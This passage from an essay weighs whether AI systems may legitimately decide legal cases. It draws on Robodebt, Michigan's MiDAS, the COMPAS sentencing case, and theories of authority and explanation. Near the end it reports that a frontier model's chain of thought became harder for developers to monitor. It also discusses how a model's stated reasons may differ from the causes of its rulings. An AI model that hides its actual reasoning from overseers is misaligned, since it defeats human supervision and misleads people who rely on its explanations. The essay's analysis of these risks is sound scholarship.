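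Before 2015, officials sometimes averaged incomes by hand when other inquiries failed. Automation made averaging the normal method. At its height, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of discrepancies staff had previously examined in a year.

In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunding the money and cancelling the remaining debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

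Nobody knows exactly how many of the sums were wrong, because the government never worked out the correct figure for most people. Early in the scheme, ministers said that about one in five people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing. But any debt based on averaging alone had no lawful basis, even if the amount was correct.

The government admitted this in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. Centrelink had claimed more than A$2,700 from her and taken her tax refund. When it later obtained her actual pay records, the overpayment came to A$1.48. The government consented to court orders declaring that it had lacked the evidence to decide that she owed the debt.

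Earlier warnings had not stopped the government from averaging people's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the practice did not fit the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question into the open, but the government did not appeal and went on averaging everyone else's income. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

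Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. The government had to show that people owed money, but in practice it made them show that they didn't, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years before. Some people did not receive the first letter because Centrelink sent it to an old address. People had a right to appeal, but a successful appeal helped only the person who brought it.

### Michigan's MiDAS

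Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Robodebt claimed that people had been overpaid. MiDAS went further and declared them guilty of fraud. Court rulings in two lawsuits, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* and *Cahoo v SAS Analytics*, describe how it worked:

1. The program compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over the weeks, which could create the same kind of false discrepancy as in Australia.
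2. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through her online account with the agency. One question was whether she had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits.
3. If she did not answer within ten days, or if she chose certain answers, the program found that she had committed fraud.
4. It then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value. A person who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000, before interest.
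5. She had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

Many claimants had found work and no longer checked their accounts. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, long after the appeal deadline. These were formally default rulings that a human could review, but they were close to final for someone who never saw the notice.

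The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The program had made 40,195 of them without human involvement, and 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false.

The cases that reached staff may have been different from those that did not, so the figures do not show that human involvement halved the error rate. Having a person in the process was still a poor safeguard. Part of the reason may be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when one should question it. The staff may also have had the same bad information as the program.

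The agency stopped the fully automated findings in 2015, after about two years, and finished its review in August 2017. By then it had returned about $21 million. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the victims could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process. That October, about nine years after the first people were accused, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

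The state had a lawful power to punish benefit fraud, so the legal failure differed from Australia's. The agency punished people without first establishing that they had meant to deceive anyone, and it treated silence as proof. It also took their property before many of them had a real chance to answer.

### Would a more accurate system have prevented the harm?

A more accurate system would have prevented much of the harm caused by Australia's Robodebt scheme. The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, which averaging could not show. A program with the real fortnightly figures would have produced far fewer false debts, and the government would have had evidence for the rest. Robodebt's worst legal fault was largely inaccuracy, so a supporter of AI can fairly object to using the scheme as an argument against better technology.

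In Michigan, accuracy would have solved less of the problem. Better wage records would have removed the false discrepancies but not explained the real ones. If two claimants both leave out $200 of earnings, one may be cheating and the other may have misread the form. A modern AI system might learn to tell such people apart more often than MiDAS did, by comparing them with thousands of earlier cases. But it would still be guessing at a person's intentions from other people's behaviour, when the agency could have made sure that the claimant received its question and had a fair chance to reply.

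Greater accuracy also doesn't ensure that accused people get notice. If MiDAS had been wrong in 1% of its automated findings instead of 85%, it would have falsely accused about 400 people instead of 34,000. That would be an enormous improvement, but any of those 400 whose questionnaire went to an account they no longer opened would still have had no notice. They might even have been worse off, because officials would have had good grounds to assume the program was right, and lawyers and journalists would have had far fewer similar cases to alert them to the problem.

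Who should bear the burden of proof is also a question of law and fairness, which a low error rate doesn't settle. The more reliable a system is, the more natural it becomes for officials to treat its output as conclusive and leave the person affected to disprove it.

Review failed because the Australian government ignored it, a problem unrelated to computers. Carney told the government in 2017 what was wrong with averaging, but it carried on for more than two years. People needed contestation, the power to challenge a decision before an impartial reviewer who can change it, and a way to make the government apply the answer to everyone in the same position. No agency has a program so good that it never needs correcting, and a government that ignores rulings against a bad program may also ignore rulings against a good one.

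These systems were also easy to understand. Anyone with a payslip and a calculator could show that a Robodebt calculation was wrong, yet the scheme lasted more than four years. A claimant would find it much harder to show where a modern AI system had made a mistake, because even its operators may be unable to explain its reasoning.

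## Do better results give a right to rule?

Robodebt and MiDAS were bad systems, so we can't judge a good one by their record. If a future AI system made fewer mistakes than human judges in a blind test on real disputes, would it have a right to decide cases?

Philosophers have argued about a human version of this question since Plato, who wanted the wise to govern. The philosopher David Estlund coined the word "epistocracy" for rule by those who know best. He opposes it, but he thinks many of its critics attack the wrong part of the argument for it.

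### The argument from better results

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, reduced the case for epistocracy to three claims, about truth, knowledge and authority. Danaher restates it in four steps:

1. Public decisions can be better or worse by standards that don't depend on how anyone reached them.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at finding the better decisions.
3. If such people exist, a decision procedure is more likely to be legitimate when they hold all or most of the power to decide.
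4. So decision procedures are more likely to be legitimate when a society concentrates authority in those people.

In the AI version, an AI system takes the place of the experts, and it doesn't have to be wise in general. Danaher, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, points out that a group might know best about only one kind of decision, and only for a while. Someone could therefore claim authority over choice of law for a program that was good at nothing else.

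Someone could reject step 1 by denying that any public decision is really better than another. Estlund objects that if fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would be as good as an election, since it gives everyone the same influence, namely none. In court, a coin toss would treat a landlord and a tenant equally and cost almost nothing, but we would still want a trial, because a trial has some tendency to reach the right decision. A pure proceduralist, who holds that only the fairness of the procedure matters, has trouble explaining that preference.

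Step 2 is a factual claim, and the evidence for it is still thin for AI. AI has achieved an excellent score on choice of law, but there is no comparable result on disputed facts. Better technology may fill that gap, so we can grant the step for the sake of argument.

The remaining step, step 3, infers a right to decide from knowing best. Estlund calls this the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows far more than her patient, but her right to operate comes from the patient's consent, and her skill is only the patient's reason for giving it. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, a study of automated decision systems, finds that theorists often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, expertise or efficiency. A supporter of AI judges therefore has to explain why being right would give the machine authority.

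### Could obeying a machine help people do what they should?

The best-known attempt to connect expertise with authority is the "service conception", which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out in *The Problem of Authority* and earlier work. Its central claim, the "normal justification thesis", is that one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating the first person's orders as binding than by working out those reasons herself. The orders should rest on those same reasons, and they replace her own judgment about what to do. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applied this theory to government decisions made with AI.

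Suppose a tenant is withholding rent because her boiler is broken. She already has reasons to pay what she owes and no more. Because she is angry and has no legal training, she judges such questions correctly 60% of the time, while an AI system does so 90% of the time. She would do better to obey the system. If she obeyed it only when she agreed with it, she would act as she would have anyway and still be right only 60% of the time. To benefit, she has to follow rulings even when they seem wrong to her. Raz's theory thus explains why people might have a duty to obey an order regardless of what it says.

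The theory's support for replacing judges is less clear. Raz compares following an authority with relying on your own judgment, so a human judge who is right 80% of the time also passes his test. If the tenant obeyed the machine while her landlord obeyed the judge, their quarrel would continue. They need a single ruling that both accept, and an established court may provide that better than a new machine that is slightly more accurate. A professor of housing law who is right 95% of the time would do worse by obeying the machine, so on Raz's test it would have no authority over her, but a court has to bind professors as well as tenants.

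The service conception has a second condition, which supporters of AI rule tend to overlook. Getting the right answer must be more important than deciding for oneself. An adviser who could pick better spouses than we do would still have no authority over whom we marry. A dispute about rent meets this condition fairly easily, since neither party may decide it alone anyway. Making a country's laws probably doesn't, if citizens have reason to care about governing themselves. So Raz's theory supports an AI small-claims court more readily than an AI parliament.

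Viehoff (2016) adds in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert can have authority over people only if they find it easier to identify the expert than to answer the original question. Otherwise the expert's authority can't make up for their unreliability, as it is supposed to. Viehoff thinks epistocracy fails this requirement because citizens with different outlooks would pick different experts. A reliable AI system might be easier to identify than a reliable human expert, because independent testers can give it thousands of cases and publish its error rate. But the testers first have to agree on the right answers, which is much easier for filing deadlines than for prison sentences.

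Other critics object to the whole approach. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason for authority. A driver who always gets home sooner with a navigation app has a good reason to follow it, but the app has no standing to demand that she do so, and she wrongs nobody when she takes another road. Raz considered a related criticism, that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, and asked whether consent or membership of a community might create one. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that sound outcomes can't fully explain the authority of democratic decisions, since the losers of an election are normally bound by its result even if a wise outsider would have chosen better.

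### Volokh's persuasion test

A supporter of AI judges also has to show that the machine's rulings are better, and lawyers disagree about what makes a ruling good. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) suggests getting around this disagreement by judging an AI on the opinions it writes and ignoring how it produces them. In the paper's "Modified John Henry Test", a program would compete with perhaps ten average human judges at writing opinions. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, would compare the opinions without knowing who wrote them, and the program would pass if it did at least as well as the average human.

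The panel members would choose the opinions that persuaded them. Volokh prefers this to a test of correctness because each expert can apply her own idea of what makes a ruling correct. If an opinion persuades her, she has concluded that its result is right.

The program could use the same measure, persuasiveness, to reach its rulings. For each possible result, it would write the most persuasive opinion it could and estimate how persuasive that opinion was. It would then choose the result whose opinion scored highest. If its drafts regularly convinced judges, Volokh would promote it from assistant to decision-maker. He would test fact-finding differently, using recorded testimony from witnesses, some lying, some truthful and some mistaken.

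An opinion's persuasiveness depends on the writer's skill as well as on the merits of the case. Suppose a tenant has a somewhat better case than her landlord. An ordinary judge who tries to write an opinion for the landlord may find that she can't make it convincing, which warns her that she is on the wrong side. That warning is missing when a program can write a convincing opinion for either side. Its two opinions will get nearly equal scores, and a quirk in the panel's taste could decide the case. Experts also disagree, as the two lawyers who compared opinions in the JudgeGPT trial sometimes did.

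Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation by skilled advocates. That is true, but no human advocate could practise on them millions of times. The test would be more reliable if the organisers sometimes had the program write opinions defending a result that the panel had earlier agreed was wrong. If the panel preferred those opinions too, a high score would not be evidence of good judgment.

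The test also cannot show that opponents are wrong to care about who makes the law. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, separates "easy" problems such as accuracy, whose solutions we can at least imagine, from the "hard" problem of whether AI-made law can keep the normative legitimacy of human-made law. Volokh's principle that only the output matters holds only if there is no hard problem. Excellent judicial opinions will not persuade someone who thinks the source of the law matters.

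### Do unelected judges already rule by expertise?

According to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), Volokh told a Stanford audience that it is hard to see why we should prefer judges "proven to produce a worse work product". This is a fair challenge, since American federal judges are unelected, hold office for life, and get the job largely because people think they are good at it. If we accept their rule, it seems inconsistent to reject a better-qualified machine for being unelected.

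Viehoff distinguishes two roles expertise might play. It might be the reason people have to obey someone, or it might only be a reason to give her an office whose authority comes from somewhere else, such as the legal system's role in coordinating what people do. Judges fit the second description. If a government passes over the best candidate and appoints a mediocre one, people are bound by the mediocre judge's rulings, not by the best candidate's opinions.

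Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in a way that avoids the usual objections to epistocracy. A judge whom elected officials appoint under a constitution holds her power through such a system, so unelected judges are not an example of expertise creating a right to rule.

This answers Volokh's challenge, but it also means that opponents of AI judges can no longer make the common objection that nobody may hold power over others without winning an election. Volokh's proposal is best read as advice about appointments, since he compares it to a law firm making an associate a partner and expects it to require changes to American constitutions. On this reading, supporters need only show that good results are a reason to appoint a machine and explain who has the right to appoint it. They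 don't have to show that the best decision-maker automatically has authority.

### Who can reasonably object?

Estlund accepts that the quality of decisions matters, but he denies that expertise is enough to give someone authority. Under his acceptability requirement, nobody may rule over others without a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. A racist's objection to equal treatment doesn't count, and neither does an objection that makes sense only to someone who is crazy or vicious. But a view can qualify and still be false, so Estlund argues that even if the pope really had access to God's will, the state could not use that fact to justify forcing atheists to obey Catholic doctrine. He applies the full requirement to the state's use of force and a weaker version to the duty to obey, but courts need both the right to use force and a duty on people to obey their rulings.

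Whether AI meets the requirement depends on the task. It is hard to imagine a qualified objection to a program that adds the legal rate of interest to a debt. But in sentencing, a defendant might grant that a program agrees with appeal judges more often than trial judges do, and still deny that this makes it just, because it leaves no room for mercy. Posner has similar doubts about strict rule-following, and few people would call him crazy or vicious. If such doubts qualify, the program's record can't justify its power over the people who hold them.

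Another qualified doubt comes from Estlund's reply to John Stuart Mill, who wanted to give educated people extra votes. Estlund concedes that education probably helps people govern well, but points out that educated people might share biases that cancel the benefit. An AI court could have the same problem. Its training data might come largely from rulings made when judges treated some groups badly, and its test questions might not reveal the resulting bias. A person from one of those groups could accept every published score and still reasonably doubt that the system would treat her well.

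The requirement is weakest in how it separates qualified from disqualified views, a line Estlund deliberately leaves unfinished. Viehoff reports that critics doubt anyone can draw it in a principled way. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen challenges Estlund's argument that people must not be ruled by experts whose status they can reasonably dispute. With the line this vague, supporters of AI authority will be tempted to call every doubt a superstition, and opponents to call every doubt reasonable. An opponent who relies on the requirement must show both that power needs this kind of acceptability and that the particular doubts about AI qualify.

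### Don't bad courts wrong people too?

Instrumentalists can also argue that incompetent rule wrongs the people subject to it. Jason Brennan, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues that citizens have a right that any power over them be held by competent people and exercised competently. He concedes that epistocracy seems to fail Estlund's requirement, but he thinks unrestricted universal suffrage is a greater injustice. His argument concerns voters, but it applies easily to courts. A careless judge who sends a defendant to prison wrongs that defendant, even if the judge let everyone speak.

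Brennan also denies that he commits the expert/boss fallacy. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes him in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* as describing the fallacy as treating expertise as a sufficient reason for holding power over others. Brennan's complaint starts from incompetence, which makes it more plausible but limits what it can prove. If a judge is too careless to keep her job, that doesn't mean a machine should have it. The government could train her, replace her with another person or add an appeal. Anyone who wants to give the job to a machine must also show that these remedies would fail or cost too much.

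Better results may help justify giving AI authority in some places. The philosopher David Estlund thinks a court must be at least minimally reliable, because it would be hard to say why anyone should respect verdicts that juries reached at random. He also argues that people can come under an authority without agreeing to it, if refusing to agree would be morally wrong. He calls this "normative consent" and illustrates it with criminal justice, whose complete absence would be a humanitarian disaster. A supporter of AI could say the same about a country where poor people have no realistic chance of a hearing, since refusing an AI court there might leave them with no court at all. The argument is much weaker where human courts work tolerably well, because someone who refuses an AI court there is still supporting a system of justice.

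### Does it matter that the superior is not a person?

The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Niko Kolodny object to epistocracy for a different reason. Christiano emphasises that citizens should be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals, and Kolodny is concerned with relations in which one person stands below another. On views like theirs, rule by a superior denies people equal standing even when the superior governs well. Estlund similarly points out that people who lose a vote have to obey the winners but can win next time, whereas if only the wise may vote, everyone else is permanently subject to them.

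An AI system may seem to escape this objection, because citizens who obey it don't have to treat another citizen as their superior, and all of them are in the same position. A litigant might even find it less humiliating to lose to a program than to a judge who went to an elite school. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) gives this idea some support, arguing that standards of legitimacy designed for human rulers apply with less force to algorithms because algorithms don't seem to have the same obligations to the public.

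But people choose the system's aims, train it and decide when to change it. Danaher considers the reply that the designers are the real rulers, and answers that this would turn rule by algorithm back into rule by an elite. If only a few engineers can change how every court decides custody cases, they stand above their fellow citizens in just the way Kolodny has in mind, though the machine makes this harder to see.

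If nobody controlled the system, citizens would be equal only as people are equal under a coin toss, since none of them would have any influence. This would satisfy equality if equality requires only that no person rank above another. Opponents who want to rule out even an uncontrolled machine therefore need the more demanding premise that equality requires an equal share in power.

The demand for an equal share in power applies more naturally to parliaments than to courts. Litigants don't vote on their own cases, since that would be unfair to their opponents. They do have an equal say over the laws and over the people who appoint judges. An AI court could preserve that say if citizens keep control of the court and the laws it applies. The equality objection is therefore weak against an AI that decides small claims under ordinary legislation, but strong against one that also governs the legislature.

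### Could a majority vote settle the matter?

If an AI judge needs someone with the right to appoint it, voters are the obvious choice. Suppose 60% of them approve a law giving an AI system the final say in small claims cases.

Estlund's theory supports the law more than one might expect. He compares democratic laws to jury verdicts, which bind us even when they are wrong, because the procedure is better than chance at finding the truth and people can accept it. Similarly, a tax law passed after open debate can, within limits, bind someone it charges more than is fair. A dissenter who thinks AI courts are a mistake seems to be in that taxpayer's position. If a legislature may send her claim to a panel of laypeople over her objection, it is hard to see why it could never send the claim to a program.

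The vote doesn't mean she has consented. Estlund rejects John Locke's view that people consent to a government by enjoying its benefits, since nobody can consent without realising it. The parties who choose an AI arbitrator give up a human decision for themselves, but the 60% are giving it up for her. A majority can't remove her right to a fair hearing merely by outnumbering her, and how far such rights can give way to speed or safety needs a separate argument. A majority vote also wouldn't make the system competent. If voters approved it because of false claims about its accuracy, their decision would lack much of the reliability that, on Estlund's account, gives democratic laws their authority.

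Voters also need to know what they are approving. A vote for "AI judges" authorises very little unless the law specifies which disputes the system may decide, what goals it must serve and who may alter it. If a company replaced the model a year later, it could not assume the public had approved the new one.

Later voters create a harder problem. If a country voted in 2027 to give AI permanent authority over its courts, nobody under 58 in 2067 would have been old enough to vote on it. Estlund (2019) describes the traditional puzzle of whether democracy is required even if voters would decide against it. One answer is that the 2027 vote had force only because each citizen had an equal say, and citizens in 2067 can claim an equal say too. On this view, the 2027 majority could appoint an AI court, but later majorities must be able to remove it.

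Constitutions also restrict later voters, often by requiring a large majority for any amendment. Requiring two-thirds of parliament to agree before abolishing an AI court would be a similar restriction, though its supporters would have to explain why a court needs such protection from the public it serves. A law that left no way to abolish the court would exceed what the first majority had the right to decide. An ordinary law that was easy to repeal would, in effect, do the same if by 2067 the country had no human judges left to take the cases back.

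## Must a legitimate ruling come from someone who can explain it and answer for it?

Suppose a country's voters have lawfully set up an AI court for small claims and kept the power to abolish it. A tenant loses her case there and has to pay her landlord £3,000. She asks why. If the only honest answer is that the system is right more often than judges are, she still doesn't know why she lost.

This lack of understanding is the basis of Danaher's case against algocracy.

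### Danaher's opacity argument

Opacity is the condition of a decision whose grounds the affected people cannot understand or inspect. Danaher separates it from privacy, since a system could collect everyone's data with their consent and still be impossible to follow. His argument has three steps:

1. Procedures that impose binding decisions on people are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them.
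2. Growing reliance on algorithms makes it harder for people to do either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher cares about results, but he holds a mixed view of legitimacy. He rejects pure instrumentalism partly because it might justify treating a witness cruelly if that led to a more accurate verdict.

Danaher thinks a taxpayer selected for an audit by a computer program must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, because a state that coerces her without giving her that chance fails to respect her as a moral equal. He thinks it isn't enough for her to know that the program looks for likely tax evaders, but Step 1 doesn't require her to follow every line of the code.

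Danaher illustrates step 2 with Amazon's warehouses, where a program assigns each item to any free shelf. The staff know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the program. He fears that public decisions will come to depend on programs in the same way, through a series of changes that each seem sensible. Companies and governments keep many programs secret. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and their programmers often can't say what those rules are. Programs also run on top of other programs, so a result may depend on interactions that nobody has studied.

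Step 2 has exceptions, such as Robodebt's simple averaging. A legislature could allow a program that adds interest to a debt and forbid one whose decisions nobody can explain. The argument is therefore a reason to restrict some algorithms rather than all of them.

### Resistance and accommodation

One response is to resist opaque systems by blocking or dismantling them. Danaher doubts that this is practical, because the technologies that supply their data are everywhere and people barely notice them. He also doubts that it is right, because algorithms can help an understaffed tax agency catch evaders, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases. Zarsky also suspects that some unease about algorithms comes from a privileged majority that human bias favours. Danaher doesn't go that far, since programmers can build their own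 biases into a system, but he concludes that we have to weigh opacity against benefits like these.

The practical doubt is weak for courts, because a parliament can require a human judge for every contested claim. It would be hard to rid a country of phones and cameras.

The other response is accommodation, which means keeping the algorithms and helping people to follow them. Danaher considers four ways of doing this:

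- Human reviewers could check the output. But they can't assess grounds that nobody can interpret, and if only specialists can interpret them, everyone else has to take the specialists' word. That would replace rule by algorithm with epistocracy.
- Drugs or implants could improve people's thinking, though probably not enough to follow a dataset with billions of components.
- Citizens could record officials as closely as officials record them. They would have more data but no better understanding of how the algorithms use it.
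- Each citizen could have an AI assistant to interpret the government's AI, or even merge with such a system. Danaher regards merging as speculative, and he doubts that an assistant would help people understand more. In chess, teams of humans and computers have done best when the human deferred to the computer, so a citizen with an assistant may just have found a second machine to obey.

He thinks some combination of review and enhancement is the most viable, but he is pessimistic about it.

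An AI assistant that explains rulings seems more realistic now than when Danaher wrote. A tenant can paste a ruling into a chatbot and get an explanation in plain language. But the chatbot has only the text of the ruling, so its explanation of how the court's system reached the result is a guess.

### Who is owed an explanation?

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people who govern with AI owe an explanation mainly to the political community, not only to the person a decision goes against. Under his "publicity requirement", reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out whether those in power have a right to that power and are using it properly.

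Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A program picks them at random and notifies only them, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. She is a constable, but she can't prove it. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to tell who has it.

This duty is less demanding than it sounds. Lazar doesn't expect a government to explain every decision to every citizen, only to be able to explain its decisions when the community asks. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, an earlier draft of the paper, describes what the explanations should cover. For an AI court that ruled on rent disputes, they would answer questions like these:

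- Which rules does the system apply, and did anyone change them to suit the software?
- What data did it learn from, and is that data proper evidence for a ruling on rent?
- Would the ruling change if the tenant were of another race and everything else stayed the same?
- Would a trivial change in the papers, or an equally accurate model, have reversed the result?
- Does the system respond to causes or only to correlations? This matters when the law asks whose fault something was.
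- Who made each choice in designing and using it, and who authorised them to do so?

Supporters of AI could object that patients sensibly prefer a drug that works to one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials to show what works, and that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. Courts often lack these safeguards, because there may be no independent way to check who deserved to win, and the state that runs the court may also be a party to the case.

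For courts, Lazar's duty is necessary but not sufficient. He thinks that someone who receives a justified decision through an improper process often has no valid complaint of her own, although the public does. But a tenant who has lost her case doesn't yet know whether the decision was justified. She needs the reasons in her own case to find out and to decide whether to appeal, because she can't learn from a published report on the system's average behaviour whether it misread her lease.

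### Can an algorithm fail in a duty it doesn't have?

Mikhail Volkov, in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher's argument is too simple. On his account, opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads rulers to violate their obligations to the public and the public's rights. A minister who conceals why she closed a hospital wrongs the people she owed an explanation. But algorithms don't seem to have obligations in the relevant sense. If so, an algorithm's opacity can't make its rule illegitimate in the way that a minister's secrecy does. Volkov concludes only that opponents of rule by algorithm need a new argument, not that such rule is legitimate.

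He is probably right that a program has no obligations to anyone, but the people who decide to use it do. A ministry that must give a tenant reasons before evicting her still has that duty after it buys software to make the decision. Otherwise a government could escape any duty to its citizens by automating the work. The legislature that approves an AI court, the officials who run it and any judge who adopts its rulings can all violate their obligations by choosing a system whose rulings they can't explain.

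A defender of Volkov's view might answer that these people need only explain why they chose the system. A minister could say that it made the fewest mistakes in independent tests. This might be enough for a program that schedules hearings, since nobody has a right to reasons for a hearing date. But it isn't enough where the state already owed reasons for the decision itself, as it does when a court takes someone's money or liberty. Volkov's argument does help show that the wrong lies in choosing to use an opaque system, not in anything the system does. The argument has more force against a system that nobody controls, but the public would then have nobody to question.

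### Are human judges any easier to understand?

Nobody can inspect a judge's mind either. She may decide by instinct and find the legal arguments afterwards. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges in the war crimes experiment, and a judge is unlikely to admit to such sympathy in a written opinion. If a legitimate ruling requires that we know the decision-maker's real motives, human courts may not be legitimate.

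Lazar finds this view of human reasoning too gloomy, but his main reply doesn't depend on that. He wants explanations of what happened in public, namely the procedure the court followed, the evidence it used, the rationale it gave, and whether it treated similar cases alike. A judge can supply all of this without revealing her private motives, and Lazar thinks algorithmic systems could supply it too.

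This is a good defence of human courts, but opponents of AI who rely on it can't fairly demand a complete account of a machine's inner workings when they don't demand one from judges. In one respect the machine is easier to examine, because testers can give it the same case a thousand times and change only the tenant's name. They can't do this with a judge, who would remember the first hearing.

### What changes when the machine writes its own reasons?

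Danaher worried about systems that produce a result without an explanation. A language model can produce a result with pages of fluent reasons, so it may seem to have solved his problem.

But the reasons given for a ruling can differ from the reasons that caused it. Suppose a model rules against the tenant and writes that clause 7 of her lease required her to report the broken boiler in writing. Clause 7 may have determined the result, or the model may have responded to the poor spelling in her statement and then written the kind of explanation that rulings usually contain. The text could be the same either way. Testers could check by running the case again without clause 7, and then with the clause restored and the spelling corrected. If only the spelling changes the result, the model's stated reason was not its actual one.

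Volokh's proposed AI judge would have this gap by design, because it would rule for the side whose opinion it rated as more persuasive. The landlord's opinion might discuss clause 7 at length, but the landlord would have won because his opinion scored higher, and neither opinion would mention the score.

Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Developers monitor these steps for signs of what the model is doing. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. This counts against the hope that models will automatically become easier to check as they become more capable. The finding is about supervising a model, not about legal rulings, and it doesn't show that the reasons Astra gives are false.

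The reasons a model composes still have some value, because an appeal judge can check whether clause 7 exists, whether the tenant broke it, and whether the law attaches that consequence to it. If all three hold, it matters much less how the model arrived at the answer, just as a proof can be valid even if the mathematician first guessed the theorem.

Judging a ruling by its stated reasons works only when those reasons determine the result. If the law allows between two and six years in prison for an offence, the same paragraph about its seriousness could support three years or five. Something else settled the number, and if it was the defendant's surname, an appeal judge who read the opinion would find no mistake. The more discretion the law leaves, the more it matters what caused the ruling. Stated reasons might therefore be enough for a choice of law under a clear rule but not for a prison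 sentence.

The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira proposes a stricter test in an article presented in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). He argues that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written reasons for the particular case and can defend them. He thinks that pattern-matching systems, however accurate overall, offer correlations instead of such reasons. That objection fits a risk score better than a language model, which can discuss a specific clause in as much detail as anyone wants. It is harder for a model to meet the requirement that someone be able to defend the reasons, though a judge who signs a draft she couldn't defend under questioning doesn't meet it either.

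### A secret score in Wisconsin

In the best-known legal test of these ideas, a human judge received a computer-generated risk assessment before sentencing a man named Eric Loomis. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The assessment, part of a report to the court, came from COMPAS, a program owned by the company Northpointe.

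COMPAS used Loomis's criminal file and an interview to rate his risk of reoffending on three scales from one to ten, and all three scores were high. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The trial judge nevertheless cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when he refused probation. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

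Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't find out how the program weighed the facts about him. He argued that this violated his right to due process, because he couldn't check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. He also objected that the score described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account.

In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Loomis's appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). All seven justices agreed on the result, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The court pointed out that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including one showing that the police had arrested him 12 times. Loomis could have corrected any errors or argued that other facts made the score misleading.

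This answers only half of Loomis's complaint. He could check and challenge the numbers that went into the formula, such as his 12 arrests, but he couldn't check whether the formula gave them too much weight, because he wasn't allowed to see it. A Robodebt victim who knew the averaging rule could show that the rule itself was wrong.

The dispute over how the program used sex shows how little anyone in the courtroom knew about it. Loomis thought the program counted being male as a risk factor. The state thought it scored men and women the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The justices never established who was right. They held that considering sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't proved the judge relied on his sex.

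But the court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severely to sentence them, and they may not treat the scores as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. A judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

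These limits are sensible, but a judge can formally comply with them even if the risk assessment determined the sentence. Loomis's judge first listed the assessment among his reasons for refusing probation. At a later hearing he said that the sentence would have been the same without it, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted that he had given it little or no weight. He may well have been right, but a judge can't know for certain what he would have done without seeing the assessment, and nobody could rerun the hearing to find out. Requiring independent reasons therefore ensures that a judge has such reasons, but it can't ensure that they produced the sentence.

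Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the Wisconsin court had failed to protect due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling stood (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

*Loomis* gives little support to AI authority, though people sometimes cite it as the case in which a court approved sentencing by algorithm. The justices allowed the score because they believed a judge had made the decision, and they said a sentence determined by the score would raise due process problems. The case also doesn't show that algorithms are beyond human understanding. COMPAS, the tool that produced the score, was secret because its maker wanted it to be, and a state can solve that problem by refusing to buy tools whose makers won't disclose how they work.

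### Must a judge be able to doubt?

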